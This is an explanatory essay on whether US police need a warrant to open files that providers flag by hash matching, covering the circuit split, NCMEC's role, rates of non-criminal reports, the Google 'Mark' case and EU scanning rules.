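The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search someone's private property. It restricts only the government, so Google can scan its users' files without a warrant. Under the private-search doctrine, if a Google employee opens a file and hands it over, the police may open the same file without a warrant, because they learn nothing that a private person hasn't already found.

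Two Supreme Court cases show the limits of the private search doctrine. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received a shipment of films by mistake, read the explicit descriptions on the boxes and called the FBI. Agents then watched the films with a projector. The Court held that they had needed a warrant, because nobody at the company had seen what the films showed. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), workers at a delivery firm opened a damaged parcel and found bags of white powder. The Court held that a federal agent could look inside again without a warrant, since he was virtually certain to find nothing else of significance.

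A file that software has matched but nobody has opened resembles both cases. An employee once looked at an identical picture, as the delivery workers looked at the powder. But nobody has looked at this user's copy, and the police have only the software's match to indicate what it contains.

### How the appeals courts have divided

Federal appeals courts, which each cover a group of states, disagree on whether police need a warrant to open an exactly matching file. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits decided in *Reddick* (2018) and *Miller* (2020) that they do not. The Eleventh Circuit agreed on 9 July 2026 in *United States of America versus Richard Edward Brillhart*, and the opinion by Judge Newsom (2026) gives the fullest defence of that view.

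Newsom argues that a hash differs from the label on a film box because a program calculates it from the file itself. A computer comparing hashes is also less likely to confuse two pictures than a person glancing at them. He considers it sufficient that a private party has examined the same file closely enough to establish that it is illegal, even if the police later look more carefully.

The opposing line of cases began with the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to pictures Google employees had already seen. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened his attachments, but a police officer did so without a warrant. He then described them in detail in applications for warrants to search the man's email and home. The court held that the officer had learned more than Google had told him. The Second Circuit in *Maher* (2024) and the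 Fourth Circuit in *Lowers* (March 2026) reached similar results.

Thacker compares a digital file to a sealed envelope. She also argues that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so Lowers doesn't lose privacy in his own copy of a file because an employee looked at a stranger's copy. Newsom replies that an exact match shows that the same file has reappeared in the suspect's account.

| Court | Case | May police open an exactly matching file without a warrant? | What happened to the evidence |
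|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick*, 2018 | Yes | Admitted |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller*, 2020 | Yes | Admitted |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart*, 2026 | Yes | Admitted |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson*, 2021 | No | Excluded |
| Second Circuit | *Maher*, 2024 | No | Admitted |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers*, 2026 | No | Admitted |
| D.C. Circuit | *Johnson*, 2026 | Undecided | Admitted |

Even where courts require a warrant, defendants have mostly lost. In *Maher*, the police had believed in good faith that they didn't need one. In *Lowers*, too much had happened between the unlawful look and the discovery of the evidence used in court. In *Johnson*, the detective had asked a judge for a warrant after his first look, and the judge told him it was unnecessary.

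Courts may stop accepting the good-faith excuse as the law becomes better known. In September 2025 a federal court in Wisconsin rejected it in the case of Peter Braun, whose files investigators had opened although no employee of the company had seen them. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025) summarises that ruling.

Only the Supreme Court can settle the split. In June 2026 Wisconsin urged it not to hear a similar dispute over a Snapchat video, according to Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026). The state argued that excluding the evidence wouldn't affect the prosecution. PPSA (2026), a group that campaigns against government surveillance, asked the justices to take what appears to be the same case.

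#### Do the terms of service settle it?

Another way to avoid the warrant requirement is to argue that Google users have no privacy in their files. Judge Randolph took this view in a separate opinion in *Johnson*. Google had told Johnson that it might examine his files and would report child pornography, and Randolph compared the software to a dog that sniffs luggage for drugs. Thacker disagrees, arguing that such a warning reduces a user's privacy but doesn't give the police free access to everything the company could see. Her position seems stronger, since almost every online service reserves the right to check for abuse, and few people would expect to lose all protection from the police by accepting its terms.

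#### How reliable is a match?

Newsom's argument depends on the accuracy of exact matching, which is well supported. The courts he cites put the chance of a false match between one in a billion and one in nine quintillion. One court's finding of 99.99% certainty is much weaker, because it would still allow 200 errors in two million matches. But even an exact match repeats any mistake in the database, and Thacker points out that the prosecutors in *Lowers* offered no evidence of how often Google's reviewers are right. NCMEC staff examine a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list NCMEC shares with companies. That list held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025.

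Whether the match is exact also matters. *Brillhart* concerned an exact match. In *Lowers*, a Google employee stated that the company's system finds "exact or very similar" imagery. The tool that flagged Johnson's videos can match a modified copy or a longer video that contains a known clip. Pan knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search, and she declined to do so herself.

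This is sensible because a similarity match is weaker evidence, as Discord's chessboards showed. A detective who receives a CyberTip should therefore be able to see which kind of match produced it.

### NCMEC's staff face the same limit

In *Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC counts as part of the government, or at least as its agent, because Congress gave it special duties and powers over these reports. Its staff therefore need a legal basis to open a file, just as the police do. The email provider AOL had matched one of an email's four attachments to a known child-abuse image. NCMEC then opened the email and all four attachments, which went beyond AOL's search because AOL had not examined the other three.

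*Lowers* shows how NCMEC staff can respect that limit. A Google employee had opened 31 of the 156 files, and the NCMEC employee opened only those 31. The detective who later received the report opened at least three that nobody had seen. She could probably have avoided the dispute by opening only files from those 31.

If no one at a company opens a file before reporting it, NCMEC's computers can still recognise it if NCMEC staff have labelled it before. A new picture is a greater problem because it may be the only evidence that a child is being abused now, and NCMEC's analysts may be unable to open it to find out. Only the company's own employees can look at it immediately without raising a constitutional question.

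A warrant requirement doesn't usually stop an investigation. The Second Circuit wrote that a hash match "may well have established probable cause for a warrant" (quoted in Techdirt's *2nd Circuit Appeals Court Says Gmail Terms Of Service Don’t Negate 4th Amendment Protections*). The judge in Johnson's case also thought that Sullivan's application justified a search, although the application left out what Sullivan had seen in the videos.

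Sending reports without review mainly takes up police time. NCMEC traced 1.9 million reports to individual US states in 2025. As an invented example, if police wanted to pursue one in ten of them and each needed two hours of extra paperwork, they would spend 380,000 hours a year on it, the work of about 210 people. An employee could often save the police that paperwork by looking at the report for a few seconds before it is sent.

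### Reports that don't concern a crime

Police in several European countries find that many CyberTips don't concern a crime. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found that 99,375 of them (48%) didn't describe a crime under German law. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning of private messages, has cited an older Swiss police figure of about 80%.

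These figures don't mean that the software was wrong at least half the time. A false match occurs when the software confuses two different files, but a report can also concern a correctly matched file that is legal where the user lives, or a picture that two teenagers lawfully exchanged. US companies apply US definitions, and Thacker reads the duty to report "apparent" abuse material as covering debatable cases too. Some reports also contain too little information to establish a crime.

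Suppose German police receive 1,000 reports and find 480 not to be criminal. Of these, 400 concern correctly identified files that are legal in Germany, 60 lack essential information, and 20 are false matches. The software identified the wrong file in only 2% of the reports, although police found 48% not to be criminal. This breakdown is invented, and false matches could instead account for most of the 480. The published total doesn't show how many reports fall into each group.

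Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They confirmed 852 (20%) as child abuse material and classified 471 (11%) as false positives. Most referrals fell into neither group. The figures are old, but they show why a single "not criminal" category isn't enough. The Council also found that police had kept personal details from reports they knew to be false.

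A company may report a user who committed no crime to the police, either because its program falsely matched a file or because the file is legal where the user lives. The difference may not matter much to the user, but a better matching program would prevent only the first mistake. Preventing the second requires someone who knows the local law.

The share of reports that involve a crime also gives little indication of who committed it. The hijacked accounts whose owners German prosecutors declined to investigate did contain illegal files.

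### Too many reports to sort

For a study published in April 2024, Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed 66 people at technology companies, NCMEC, police forces and other organisations. The officers said they received far more reports than they could investigate and had no good way to tell which were most urgent. Two reports could look almost identical, yet one might lead to someone who had shared a shocking picture as a bad joke and the other to someone who was abusing a child.

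The Stanford researchers blamed part of this on how companies complete the reports. Some companies left out important details about the user or the offence, and some failed to tick the box that shows whether an employee has viewed the file. That unticked box alone could force the police to seek a warrant to open a file that an employee had already seen. The researchers also found that NCMEC had trouble keeping its technology up to date and that the law limited how far it could direct companies. The study relied on interviews, which are better for identifying problems than for measuring them.

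Judging by NCMEC's figures, poor reports remain common. In 2025, more than 10% of companies' reports contained too little information to establish where the offence happened. NCMEC classed more than 18.8 million reports as "referrals", which contain enough for the police to act on, and more than 4.5 million as "informational", which contain too little or concern widely shared images it has received many times. These add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, presumably because it counted some more than once. Amazon's AI division alone sent over 1.1 million reports of possible abuse images in AI training data, without any usable information about an offender or victim.

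#### The dispute over Meta's tips

The complaints about Meta became public in February 2026, during New Mexico's trial against the company. Investigators from the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, a network supported by the Justice Department, said Meta's automated tools were flooding them with "junk". One New Mexico agent testified that his department's tips from Meta had doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that many lacked essential images, videos or text (Newser, *US Child Abuse Investigators*, 2026).

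Meta replied that the Justice Department had praised its cooperation and that Meta labels tips so investigators can find the urgent ones. NCMEC confirms that Meta has also supported a tool that lets police sort and share reports.

Neither side has published the share of Meta's tips that investigators could use, which would settle the dispute. NCMEC names 12 companies whose reports mostly failed to show where an offence had happened, and Meta isn't among them. That is some evidence in Meta's favour, but a report can give the right location and still describe nothing illegal. The agent's testimony is also limited, because he was a witness for a state that was suing Meta and one department's experience may not be typical.

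The doubling doesn't prove that the software got worse, because a 2024 law that extended the duty to report to enticement and trafficking contributed to large increases in both categories across the industry. Between 2024 and 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158% and reports of trafficking by 323%. These reports often depend on what people wrote to each other, so a tip without the text is much less useful than one that contains a known abuse image. A random audit of Meta's tips would be more informative if it separated those an employee had read from those nobody had.

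### The father whom Google reported

Human review before reporting would have prevented many mistakes, but it didn't prevent one of the best-known. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to Google's servers. Two days later Google disabled his account, and he lost access to his email, his phone number and years of family pictures. Kashmir Hill reported his story in the New York Times in August 2022, calling him Mark.

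The photographs were new, so their hashes couldn't have been on any existing list. Google's classifier flagged them as possible abuse, and a human reviewer examined them before the company reported Mark. A Google manager told Hill that the reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness. Paediatricians had trained the reviewers to recognise such signs, but they weren't doctors. Google then searched the rest of the account and found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which it also considered a problem. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it sounded like a private family moment.

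The San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account.

The reviewers had judged the photographs without the information that explained them. Mark could have shown them the nurse's request and the doctor's diagnosis, but Google didn't ask him before it sent the report. Companies have a good reason not to ask every suspect, because an abuser could destroy evidence or threaten the child. But a company could still search the material it already holds for an innocent explanation, such as a message to a clinic sent within minutes of the photographs. When Google searched Mark's account after the first flag, it was looking for more evidence of abuse.

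Google had a second chance to correct the mistake when the police cleared Mark. The police had read far more of his account than the reviewer who accused him, so Google had little reason to prefer its own judgement. A company should reopen an appeal when a user shows that the police have cleared them.

### Europe's temporary rules on scanning

Most of these reports depend on scanning that EU privacy law would otherwise restrict. When the EU extended its rules on confidential communications to online messaging services in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning private messages there. According to NCMEC, reports about users in the EU fell by 58% in the following 18 weeks. The drop shows how much detection depended on the software, but not how many of the missing reports would have helped a child.

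In 2021 EU legislators created a temporary exemption that allowed services to resume voluntary scanning. Under it, a company may report a match to known abuse material automatically, but a person must confirm suspected new material or grooming before the company reports it. This rule would have required someone to look at photographs like Mark's, as someone at Google did.

Companies that use the exemption must publish data on their scanning, including error rates. In December 2023, the European Commission's first report on the results found that the companies' figures were too incomplete and inconsistent to show whether the scanning was proportionate. Some companies counted accounts and others counted files, so their figures could not simply be added together.

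In 2024 the EU extended the exemption until 3 April 2026 while it negotiated a permanent law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by another two years. The permanent law has been much harder to agree on because one version, which Wilde and hundreds of researchers opposed, would have forced companies to scan.

### The case for automatic reports

Child abuse images circulate for years. NCMEC has received pictures of one child more than 1.4 million times over two decades. In 2025, 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent it were unique. If staff had to open every copy, they would repeatedly see the same abuse without learning anything new, and more strangers would see the child. Hash matching lets staff look once and concentrate on pictures that nobody has identified.

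The courts that require a warrant for unopened files therefore create an awkward incentive for companies to have employees open files whose contents the company already knows, because that helps the police most. A company could limit the harm by opening one file in each report, which in Johnson's case would have meant opening 19 videos instead of about 220. The police could then have viewed those 19 without a warrant in any circuit and used them to apply for a warrant to open the rest.

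The volume of reports is a weaker argument against human review at the largest companies. If Meta's employees spent a minute on each of its two million quarterly reports about photos and videos, the work would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 75 full-time reviewers. Meta could easily afford that. But each reviewer would have to look at about 27,000 reports of child abuse every three months, which would be a terrible job, even in short shifts.

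Automatic reports are also faster, but the longest delay often comes after the report leaves the company. The reports about Johnson reached Sullivan within about two months, and police arrested Johnson a year after Google flagged him. In *Lowers*, the report sat in one office for half a year. An extra hour at Google would have made no difference in either case. An hour could matter a great deal to a child in immediate danger, but somebody usually has to read the conversation or look at the picture to recognise that danger.

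The case for reporting automatically is strong when a file exactly matches a carefully checked hash. A person who opened the file would rarely find a different picture, and could not tell from it whether a stranger had taken over the account. The case is much weaker for similarity matches, new images and suspicious conversations, where the software may have misclassified the material. At ten minutes each, the 660,000 reports Meta sends each quarter about interactions with children would take about 110,000 hours to review, which would require about 245 people. Without that review, the police would have to do the same reading later, with less information about the account.

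A company that reports automatically also needs a way to correct a mistake repeated across reports. If a reviewer discovers that a picture in the database is harmless, deleting its hash prevents new reports but doesn't help anyone already reported. The company should find every CyberTip that relied on that hash and tell NCMEC, which can pass the correction to each police force that received one of those tips.
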